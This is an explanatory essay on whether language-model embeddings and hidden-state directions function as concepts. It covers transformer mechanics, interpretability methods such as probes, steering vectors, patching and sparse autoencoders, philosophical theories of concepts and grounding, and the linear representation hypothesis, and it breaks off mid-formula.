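# Whether neural network representations act as concepts: directions, composition, names, adjacency and context

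## What an embedding is, and how researchers read and change one

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network has learned to use for a word, a piece of text or some other input. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training by correcting the network's errors on many examples. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first turn text into vectors and then do arithmetic on vectors at every later step. Researchers often speak of these vectors as if they held concepts, with one standing for dogs and another for politeness. How accurate this is depends partly on what a concept is and partly on what people can measure in a vector.

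### One sentence through a transformer

A language model takes the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the model draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it and runs again on the longer text. In the example, once "all" is appended, the model gives 0.77 to "the".

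Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein. Each model has a fixed vocabulary in which every token has a number. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) gives the size of Meta's Llama 3 vocabulary as 128,256 tokens.

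Next, the model looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's input embedding. It contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's older GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. The Llama table has 128,256 rows, so it holds about 525 million numbers, all learned in training. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the starting vector as also including a position embedding, which marks the token's place in the sequence.

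The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each token's vector is a running total of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

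A layer adds two things. Its attention part moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds in a weighted mixture of their vectors, after passing them through learned matrices. At "for", the weights might fall mostly on "thanks". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector by itself, with no access to the neighbours. Let h be a token's vector as it enters the layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

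h′ = h + attention(h and the earlier tokens' vectors)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

which is the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, give in fuller notation. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers and h were (2, 0, 1). If attention contributes (0, 1, 0), the total becomes (2, 1, 1), and if the MLP then contributes (−1, 0, 1), it becomes (1, 1, 2). After 32 layers the vector equals the starting embedding plus 64 such contributions.

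After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which are the model's probabilities for the next token. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Any information the model uses to rank "all" above "of" must therefore be in the vector at "for", the last token, before the unembedding is applied.

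### One word, two kinds of vector

The token "bank" has one row in the table, so it starts from the same input embedding in "The river burst its bank" and "The cashier locked the bank". After the first layer the two vectors can differ, because attention has mixed in "river" in the first sentence and "cashier" in the second. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer, after earlier layers have mixed in the context. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term for the value of the residual stream at that token and layer. A five-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces five input embeddings and 160 hidden states.

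Word order matters more here than it would for a human reader, who can look back. In "The bank of the river", the hidden states at "bank" contain nothing about the river because that word comes later. Only the vectors at "river" and after it can combine information from both words.

Many papers call all of these vectors embeddings, but Elhage and colleagues objected because a token's residual stream often carries information about other tokens. Word2vec and similar programs learned an older kind of embedding, with one fixed vector per word. With these vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" famously comes out near "queen". Khatir and colleagues distinguish these older embeddings from a transformer's input embeddings, which are learned together with the rest of the network.

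### Symbols and distributed representations

A token's number in the vocabulary is a discrete symbol whose form gives no information about its meaning. If "dog" is entry 5,000, entry 5,001 may be anything. Logic has long used symbols of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, recall the custom of writing the meaning of "dog" as DOG, and the linguist Barbara Partee's joke that the meaning of life is LIFE′. Such symbols distinguish dogs from cats, and every occurrence of a symbol is identical, which suits rules and proofs. But DOG is no closer to CAT than to CHAIR, so someone has to record separately that dogs are more like cats than chairs.

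In a distributed representation, many numbers together carry a meaning, and each number also helps carry other meanings. Barez and colleagues trace the idea in neural networks to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. In an earlier, simpler example from 1957, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues described words by three ratings, for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak" was rated (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "music" (7.7, 5.6, 6.5), so the two words are about equally intense but far apart in pleasantness.

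Unlike Osgood's numbers, the 4,096 numbers in a language model's vector have no names, because training produces whatever arrangement helps prediction. Elhage and colleagues add a mathematical reason not to expect names. If the whole space of the residual stream were rotated, and all the matrices that take vectors out of it or add vectors to it were rotated to match, the model would behave the same. The seventeenth number therefore has no special status, so researchers look for meaning in directions.

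### Dot product, cosine and direction

The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the results. For (3, 4) and (2, 1) it is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 4) has length 5. Long vectors tend to give large dot products whatever they stand for, and the usual remedy is to divide the lengths out:

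cosine similarity of v and w = (v · w) / (length of v × length of w)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In one example, Jurafsky and Martin count how often words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Cherry" has the counts (442, 8, 2), "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The dot product of "cherry" and "information" is 40,716, but dividing it by the product of their lengths, about 2.29 million, gives a cosine of only 0.018. The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, even though the vector for "information" is more than twice as long.

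Two vectors have the same direction if one is a positive multiple of the other. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, and scaling either to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). If a direction represents a quantity, researchers can read that quantity from a hidden state by taking the dot product of the state and the length-one vector, which measures how far the state extends in that direction. For the state (2, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Researchers can change the quantity by adding a multiple of the length-one vector to the state. Adding three times the vector gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading to 5.

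### Information that is present and information that the model uses

If a researcher can tell from the hidden state at "bank" whether a sentence concerns a river, the information is present, meaning that some formula can recover it from the vector. The model uses that information only if later layers depend on it, so that changing it would change the output. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Five tools recur in this research, and they differ in whether they can show that information is present or that the model uses it.

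A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They gather sentences with "bank", label each one "river" or "money", record the hidden state h at some layer, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for "river" and negative for "money". Then they test the formula on sentences they didn't use for training. High accuracy is evidence that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the label. For example, a probe for part of speech can succeed by picking up word frequency. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train a second probe on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. The gap will be small if the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information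 may be there in a form too complicated for that probe.

The difference of means is a simpler method. Researchers average the hidden states of the river sentences, average those of the money sentences, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1), and its direction is the candidate for "river rather than money". The direction also includes any other average difference between the two sets. For example, if more of the river sentences than the money sentences are in the past tense, the direction will partly reflect past tense. On its own, the method gives evidence only that the distinction is present in the hidden states.

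A steering vector is a vector v that researchers add to hidden states while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. The vector often comes from a difference of means or from the weights of a probe. If adding a vector for the river sense of "bank" makes the model continue a neutral sentence about a bank with mud and reeds, that is evidence that the model uses the direction. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strong push can create a hidden state that no ordinary text would produce. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering may shift several properties at once, or work through a different pathway from the one researchers suppose. The result shows that the model responds to the direction when researchers add it, but not how much the model relies on it otherwise.

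Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, so the inserted state is one the model itself produced. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure with three runs. The first run takes "The river burst its bank, which was" and stores the hidden state at "bank". The second takes "The cashier locked the bank, which was" as the baseline. The third repeats the cashier sentence but replaces the hidden state at "bank" with the stored one, at the same layer and position. Suppose the probability of "muddy" as the next word is 0.30 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.23 in the third. The patch has then moved the probability (0.23 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02), or three quarters, of the way from the baseline to its value in the first run. This is evidence that the model uses the information in the copied state, but it doesn't show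 which part of the state produced the effect. To tie the effect to one concept, researchers copy only the part of the state that lies along a candidate direction.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For states of 4,096 numbers and a dictionary eight times that size there are 32,768 entries, of which perhaps 32 take part in any one sum. In the basic version, training minimises

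squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

where a coefficient tells how much of an entry goes into the sum. The first term keeps the rewritten state close to the original, and the second drives most coefficients to zero. Each dictionary entry is a feature. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the texts on which its coefficient is largest and look for what they have in common. A feature that is active on river banks and nowhere else shows that the information is present. For use they need an intervention, such as clamping, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes: they fix the feature's coefficient at a chosen value and watch what happens to the output.

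A claim that a model uses some information can mean that the information is sufficient for some behaviour, which researchers test by supplying it where it was missing, as in patching. It can also mean that the information is necessary, which they test by deleting it. To delete the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the state (2, 1), they subtract twice the direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the reading is zero. If the behaviour then breaks down, and the deletion removed nothing else, the model needed the deleted information. If the behaviour survives, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

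### What a concept would have to do

Six tests help determine whether a vector or direction acts as a concept. A concept has to be identifiable, so that two people who look for it carefully find the same thing. It has to combine with other concepts in a way that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It has to be separable from its word, since French speakers have the concept of a dog without the English noun. People should be able to name it and check that the name is right. It should be nearer to related concepts than to unrelated ones, provided that nearness between vectors indicates relatedness. Finally, it has to keep its meaning across contexts, or change it in a way that the context explains.

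## What it takes for a vector to count as a concept

People use the concept of a dog to pick out dogs in a park, to expect barking when they see one, and to think about dogs that have never existed. In *Concepts at the Interface*, a philosopher's account of how people think, Shea (2024) asks the reader to imagine a crab skiing in a graduation gown. No memory matches the description, but most people can work out what the crab does with its claws, because their concepts of crabs and skiing each supply relevant knowledge.

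Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what concepts are, but they largely agree on the requirements for one. A concept sorts things into categories and supports inference, so anyone who learns that Fred is a dog can conclude that somebody has to feed him. It can be recombined with other concepts, and it is about something, in this case dogs. It also stays the same from one use to the next. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, illustrate this last requirement with an example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "rabbits" expresses the same concept in both premises. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, adds that a concept should also be stable between people so that they can use it to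 communicate.

Some theorists use "concept" to mean everything a person has stored about something, such as dogs, while others mean the item that takes part in a particular thought. Shea separates the two because a thought about dogs draws on only a small part of what the person has stored. In a language model, the stored information would be spread over the parameters. A hidden state at the word "dog" is at best comparable to the item in a particular thought, so there is no reason to expect that one vector to contain everything the model has learned about dogs.

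### Definitions, prototypes and inferential roles

On the oldest account, a concept is a definition, a list of features that all its instances have and nothing else has. This makes category membership and inference easy to explain. But the account has trouble explaining why people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, since both satisfy any definition of a bird equally well. And for many everyday words, no one has found a satisfactory definition.

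Prototype theory explains the difference in speed. It holds that a concept is a typical example, and that a thing belongs to the category to the extent that it resembles the example. Robins resemble the typical bird more than geese do. But people also find some even numbers more typical than others, even though 806 is exactly as even as 4, so typicality cannot decide membership in concepts such as "even number".

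The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors gives a related account, in which a concept is a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as sweetness or size. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) gives the formal condition that the region must be convex, so that any point between two instances is also an instance. If 7 and 9 on a scale of sweetness count as sweet, 8 does too. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) contrasts such regions with word embeddings, which are single points and have no boundary. A probe for "dog" supplies a boundary. If w · h + b is positive for two hidden states, it is positive for every state on the line between them, so a direction together with a threshold marks out a convex region, though a very simple one with a single flat boundary.

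According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. "Postage stamp", for example, means what it does because of its links to letters, payment and delivery. The account has trouble explaining how people change their minds. A child who learns that dolphins are mammals draws new inferences about dolphins, mammals and fish. If inferences determine concepts, all three concepts have changed, and the child has acquired a different concept of dolphins rather than corrected an old belief about them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, count this among the account's well-known problems.

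### The case for vectors

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that each of these accounts describes something true about human concepts, and that one format can accommodate all of it. They start from the premise that a theory of concepts must explain typicality, relations, definitions and improvised categories together.

Distances between vectors represent typicality and similarity. For example, the vector for "robin" can lie closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" does, which makes the robin the more typical bird. The psychologist Roger Shepard showed how to place items in a space so that the distances match people's judgements of similarity. His method produces a colour wheel from judgements about pairs of colours, even though the circular arrangement isn't built into the method.

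Relations come from arithmetic on vectors, as with "king" and "queen". The general rule for completing "A is to B as C is to what?" is

x = C + (B − A)

so that "car" is to "cars" as "apple" is to the vector at apple + (cars − car), which should lie near "apples". Piantadosi and colleagues concede that this method has flaws and that other geometric comparisons fit human analogies better. For relations with several participants, such as causing, they appeal to vector symbolic architectures. These are systems that assign a vector to each symbol and link symbols by operations such as multiplying their vectors number by number. Their designers built them partly in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot explain how people systematically recombine concepts.

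A network can map a word and a phrase that defines it to nearby vectors, and researchers have trained networks to produce a definition from a word's vector and to find the vector from a definition. On the view that concepts are vectors, people can use language to generate a definition from a concept, but the concept doesn't consist of that definition. The view also covers categories that people make up on the spot, such as things to give someone who has just published a book. People judge quickly and consistently which gifts are suitable, and find some more typical than others. A suitable network represents the whole phrase as a single vector, which can function like the vector for a word.

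The last premise concerns where a vector gets its meaning. Piantadosi and colleagues use fractions as an example. A computer without built-in fractions can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add pairs by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

A fraction can be written as a pair of numbers, so that adding (1, 2) and (1, 3) gives (5, 6), just as a half plus a third is five sixths. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because the rules for adding pairs treat it that way. Logicians call this Church encoding, the use of one system's workings to reproduce another's. If concepts get their meaning in the same way, the fact that a vector looks meaningless on its own does not rule it out as a concept.

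These premises support the conclusion that vectors could do everything concepts do, but they give less reason to think that only vectors could. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that a grid of cells blinking on and off by local rules can also carry out any computation, so Church encoding works there too. Vectors are the better candidate because they provide graded similarity without extra mechanisms and resemble the activity of neurons.

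The premises are also in tension. Many vector symbolic architectures use random vectors, which are nearly at right angles to one another in high dimensions, and this keeps linked symbols from being confused. But then "robin" is no closer to "bird" than "carburettor" is. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that people hold one shared vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, such as judging similarity or composing a thought. They present this as work still to do. Their thesis is also about people, so even if every human concept is a vector, a given vector in a language model may not be a concept.

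### Knives, dogs and the grounding problem

Lake and Murphy (2021) argue in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* that vectors learned from text do not do what word meanings do for people. In their example, someone at dinner sees a crusted blade and says "That knife is dirty." A listener fetches another knife, but the first speaker wanted something else and asks for a butter knife. To follow this exchange, a person must connect words with what they see, what they want and what they can do. People must also understand combinations they have never heard, such as "a real apartment dog", and revise their beliefs when told that dolphins are mammals.

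Lake and Murphy accept that text-based vectors predict human judgements of word similarity fairly well, but they object that similarity is a small part of meaning. Suppose Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her friend understands at once, because the word "dog" brings to mind knowledge about feeding, walks and lonely animals. In people, the sight of a dog and the word "dog" lead to the same concept, but a network trained only on text has no counterpart to the sight.

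The largest model that Lake and Murphy examined was GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Later systems can do much of what is on their list: they caption photographs, follow instructions, use tools and, in some robots, control movement. Their question about where meaning comes from is harder to settle by pointing to better behaviour. It goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. The dictionary defines each unknown word with more unknown words, and nothing in it connects any of them to the world.

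Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate the worry for language models. Unlike Harnad's symbols, vectors are placed according to how words are used, so "cat" lies near "dog" because the two words occur in similar contexts. But this only connects words with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the problem as one of referential grounding, which concerns what connects a representation with the thing it represents. They set aside whether a model understands anything or has a mind.

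One reply is that meaning doesn't need such a connection. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear object to refer to, and that text contains ample evidence of the roles such concepts play. The reply seems stronger for "justice" than for "dog". It draws on the philosopher Ned Block's version of role semantics, but Millière and Buckner add that Block included links to perception and action among the roles. They also doubt that a statistical association between two words amounts to an inference from one to the other.

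Another reply is based on how names refer. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because they picked up the name from others in a chain that leads back to its bearer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words may belong to such chains too. Critics answer that a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear that a model intends anything. The argument also concerns the words a model produces, which could refer to dogs even if no vector inside the model does.

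Coelho Mollo and Millière's own reply does concern internal states. It draws on teleosemantics, a theory of meaning that ties what a state represents to what evolution, learning or training selected it for. To represent a thing, a state must carry information about it and must have been selected because it carried that information. Text supplies information about dogs indirectly, since people who live among dogs wrote it. In their 2026 summary of the argument, they locate the selection mainly in fine-tuning, the further training that rewards a chatbot for accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so fine-tuning favours states that track the world. Camera images or a robot body are neither necessary for this nor enough by themselves.

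*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes the last step. Human annotators judge the answers, so fine-tuning selects for agreement with what people believe. If every annotator shared a mistake about dogs, training would favour the states that reproduced it. This is a fair description of the training, but the same reasoning may wrongly imply that some human beliefs aren't about the world. A pupil whose teachers are all wrong about dogs also learns to agree with them, and few would deny that the pupil's mistaken beliefs are about dogs.

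Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies the same kind of theory to word2vec and reaches a more modest answer: the descriptive content of a word embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The way such vectors are trained makes this plausible. In one version of word2vec, which Lake and Murphy describe, the program averages the vectors of the words around a gap and scores each candidate word w by

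score(w) = w · (average of the context vectors)

Suppose the vectors for the context words in "Chris bit into the juicy ___" average to (1, 2). If "plum" is (2, 1) and "stapler" is (−1, 0), their dot products with that average are 4 and −1. With only these two candidates, softmax gives "plum" a probability of about 0.993. Training adjusts the vector for "plum" only to improve predictions of where the word occurs.

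On Mallory's view, the embedding of "plum" has genuine content, contrary to the charge that it means nothing, but that content is about the word and its neighbours rather than the fruit. This view fits word2vec well, but it is less clearly right for a chatbot's hidden states, which fine-tuning has shaped and many later computations use.

### The vector and what it is about

Much of this dispute depends on the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content, which the phrase "the vector is a concept" obscures. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, define the vehicle as the physical state that realises the representation and the content as what the representation is about. In a road map, the vehicle is inked paper and the content is the layout of the roads. In a language model, the vehicle might be a hidden state or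 a direction, and the content might be dogs or the contexts of the word "dog". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content.

Properties of the vehicle need not carry over to the content. The written words "cat" and "car" differ by one letter, but cats have little in common with cars. Likewise, a small angle between two vectors is a fact about the vehicles, not necessarily about what they represent. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the system uses it. Attention computes dot products between transformed vectors, so nearness can affect a transformer's computation. A cosine that a researcher calculates but the model doesn't use is weaker evidence of what the model represents.

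A vehicle's content also doesn't have to be something people would recognise. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that training leads models to track things that matter for prediction but match no human concept. If so, an English label on a direction may only approximate its content.

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, gives a reason to worry about the labels researchers give to concepts in networks. Researchers usually identify a concept by examples, which show only part of its extension (the things that fall under it). Examples also don't determine the inferential relations that are part of the concept's meaning, such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. Animals with hearts and animals with kidneys are roughly the same animals, so no collection of photographs could show which of the two concepts a network had learned.

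Räz draws his own case from network dissection, which matches single units of an image network to entries in a fixed list of concepts. In a network that classified scenes, the method found a unit for airplanes that helped the network recognise airfields and hangars. But the image region that activates such a unit also shows a tube with wings, and if the list has no entry for what the unit really detects, even the best match will be wrong. Researchers can avoid the fixed list by choosing their own examples, but examples still leave the meaning open. Räz concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is "severely limited", though he accepts evidence that networks represent some inferential relations. As a partial remedy, he proposes looking for the same concept with several methods that have different weaknesses.

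### Tests that a vector can fail

Some of these requirements translate into experiments fairly directly. Yetman's first condition for an internal state R to represent a property z is that R carries information about z:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

H(R) measures how unpredictable R is, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable R remains once z is known. If R is on for river sentences and off for money sentences, and the two kinds are equally common, then H(R) is one bit and H(R | z) is zero, so R carries one bit of information about the topic. If R is unrelated to the topic, it carries no information about it.

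Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, so Yetman also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour concerning z, and that R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A street map used to soak up spilled milk still carries information about the streets and still has effects, but it isn't working as a map. For a language model, this means that an intervention on a "dog" direction must change the output in ways that have to do with dogs, not merely disrupt it.

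A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain and bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees and is never mistaken. In teleosemantics, the state instead represents what it has the function of detecting, so it can be mistaken. Millière and Buckner describe a test for such errors, which requires a theory like this to fix what counts as correct. A model is given a sentence with a singular subject and wrongly predicts a plural verb. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the hidden state as plural, then shift the state until the probe classifies it as singular. If the model now predicts the right verb, that is evidence that the state had misrepresented the subject.

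Lovering and Pavlick turned several of Fodor's conditions on concepts into pass-or-fail tests and ran them on five image networks. They drew pictures in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. A network passed the first test if its labels changed correctly when only one of these properties changed. The second test required a probe for a property such as "horizontal" to work on classes it was not trained on. The probe gives a workable test of whether two hidden states represent the same property, because the states are almost never identical but can fall on the same side of the probe's boundary. For the third test, the researchers deleted one property from the representation and checked that the others survived. The fourth required that, after the deletion of a property that defined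 its class, a picture get the right label no more often than by chance.

The networks did well on the first three tests and failed the fourth. This suggests that the properties were present and separable. It is weaker evidence that the labels didn't depend on them, because the deletion method removed only the most prominent direction for each property and may have left the same information in others. Shani says the field still has no agreed criteria for telling a concept that a model encodes from something that merely correlates with a probe.

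For a direction that supposedly stands for dogs, the requirements come to the following tests.

| Requirement | Experiment | The direction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts things | Train a probe on terriers and try it on poodles | accuracy falls to chance |
| Makes a difference | Change only this direction | the output stays the same, or changes in ways unrelated to dogs |
| Supports inference | Swap "dog" for "cat" inside the model and ask what noise the animal makes | the name changes but the conclusions do not |
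| Can be wrong | Examine cases where the model takes a wolf for a dog | the direction reads "no dog", or correcting it leaves the error in place |
| Is identifiable | Search again with other data and another method | the searches find directions with different effects |
| Recombines | Compare "dog bites man" with "man bites dog" | nothing in the model separates the biter from the bitten |
| Is separable from its word | Use "chien", a picture or a description | the direction responds only to "dog" |
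| Is nameable | Ask people to predict from the label where the direction is active | they do no better with it than with a wrong label |
| Is near related concepts | Compare distances with what the model does | nearness predicts nothing about its behaviour |
| Survives context | Try the direction in stories, jokes and veterinary advice | its effect changes and the context does not explain why |
| Is about dogs | Find cases where facts about dogs and common phrases about dogs disagree | it follows the phrases |

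The last test is the least decisive, because a model can learn the facts from other sentences and because the result may depend on which theory of content one accepts. The other tests need a comparison, because adding a large vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Researchers therefore have to try random vectors of the same length before they conclude that an effect has to do with dogs.

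## The claim that concepts are directions

Most of the tests in the table assume the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that a concept has its own direction in the space of hidden states. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and others stated it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

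The claim could be about all concepts or just some of them. In its strong form, every concept that a network uses has a direction. A single counterexample would refute this, and researchers have found several, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In its weak form, some concepts have directions, which one good example establishes and no counterexample can refute. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether particular concepts in particular models have directions, and what it means for a concept to have one.

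### Shared lines, probes and steering

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found three meanings of "linear representation" in use. In the subspace version, the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention version, adding a steering vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

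To compare these, Park and colleagues start from the last step of a language model. There the model has a hidden state h for the context and an output vector u(y) for each token y, taken from the unembedding matrix. The probability of y is

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / (sum of exp(h · u(y′)) over all tokens y′)

They define a concept as anything about the output that can change by itself, and they consider only concepts with two values. All the word pairs that differ only in gender define the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

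The subspace version now says that there is a vector g for which

u(queen) − u(king) = α × g

and that the same g works for every other pair, with a positive number α that may differ from pair to pair. The measurement version follows in one step. Suppose that the next word is either "king" or "queen". The sum in the formula for P cancels, which leaves

log (P(queen) / P(king)) = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = α × (h · g)

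So g serves as the weights of a probe for gender. Taking a direction from word pairs also avoids a problem with training a probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could pick up signs of maleness as well.

For the intervention version, Park and colleagues compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second makes female words more likely and should not change the odds for any separable concept. If the hidden states of all such pairs differ in the same direction, that direction s is the steering vector. Its dot product is positive with the gender vector g and zero with the corresponding vector for any separable concept. Adding s to h therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

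### The causal inner product

The reading direction g and the steering direction s are usually different vectors, because training determines only the dot products between hidden states and output vectors. Suppose that g is (1, 1) for male⇒female and (1, −1) for English⇒French, which are at right angles. If we double the first number in every output vector and halve the first number in every hidden state, the state (3, 2) becomes (1.5, 2), and its dot product with the gender direction is still 5. All the other dot products also stay the same, so the probabilities don't change. But the two reading directions are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Training could have produced either arrangement, so the ordinary angle between two concept directions need not be meaningful.

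Park and colleagues respond by choosing a different inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors that plays the part of the dot product. They require that separable concepts come out at right angles and call any rule that meets this requirement a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French gives almost no information about whether it is male or female. Under this assumption they can use

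⟨v, w⟩ = v · C⁻¹w

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. It records how widely they spread along each axis and how the spreads are related. If the stretched vectors above have a variance of 4 on the first axis and 1 on the second, with no correlation, then C⁻¹ divides the first number by 4. The product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 = 0, and the right angle is back.

The same matrix turns a reading direction into a steering direction, by s = C⁻¹g. For gender this gives (0.5, 1). Adding it to a hidden state raises the gender reading by 2 and leaves the language reading unchanged. Adding the reading direction (2, 1) itself would raise the language reading by 3, and the model would drift into French. With this inner product, a list of word pairs therefore yields both a probe and a steering vector, so the three versions become one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis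 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the step as a change of coordinates that puts hidden states and output vectors into one shared space and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues say that a class of inner products meets their requirement and that they have no principle for picking one, so they take the simplest.

They tested the scheme on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts: 22 from a standard set of analogies, four pairs of languages, and the contrast between common and rare synonyms. For each concept, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one and checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up far better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The direction for French⇒Spanish also separated passages of French and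 Spanish Wikipedia, but the direction for male⇒female did not. To test steering, they used prompts such as "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". At a strength of 0.4, the gender vector made "queen" the most likely word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In the related tests, the odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed.

This argument applies only to the last layer, because the proof relies on the formula for P, which holds only for the vector that the unembedding multiplies. A vector added at layer 10 of a 32-layer model passes through 22 more layers, which may amplify, cancel or transform it. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers, but most of the experimental support comes from those layers. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering tend to work best about halfway through a model, for instance at layer 15 of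 28 for a group of properties that included truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy. The non-linear arrangements in their survey turn up most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts directions, and nobody has explained this mismatch.

Not every concept has a suitable word pair. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no two single tokens differ only in truthfulness. A pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and playing-card rank. Averaging over many pairs helps with this ambiguity, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ in gender but not in card rank.

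### Why training might produce directions

Nothing in the training of a language model asks for directions, so their appearance needs an explanation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive one from a simple picture of text. Behind any passage there are some underlying variables, such as its tense, topic or sentiment, and both the context and the next token depend on them. If a model predicts the next token as well as possible, then under certain conditions its final hidden state is approximately

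h ≈ A × (log-probabilities of all values of all variables, given the context) + b

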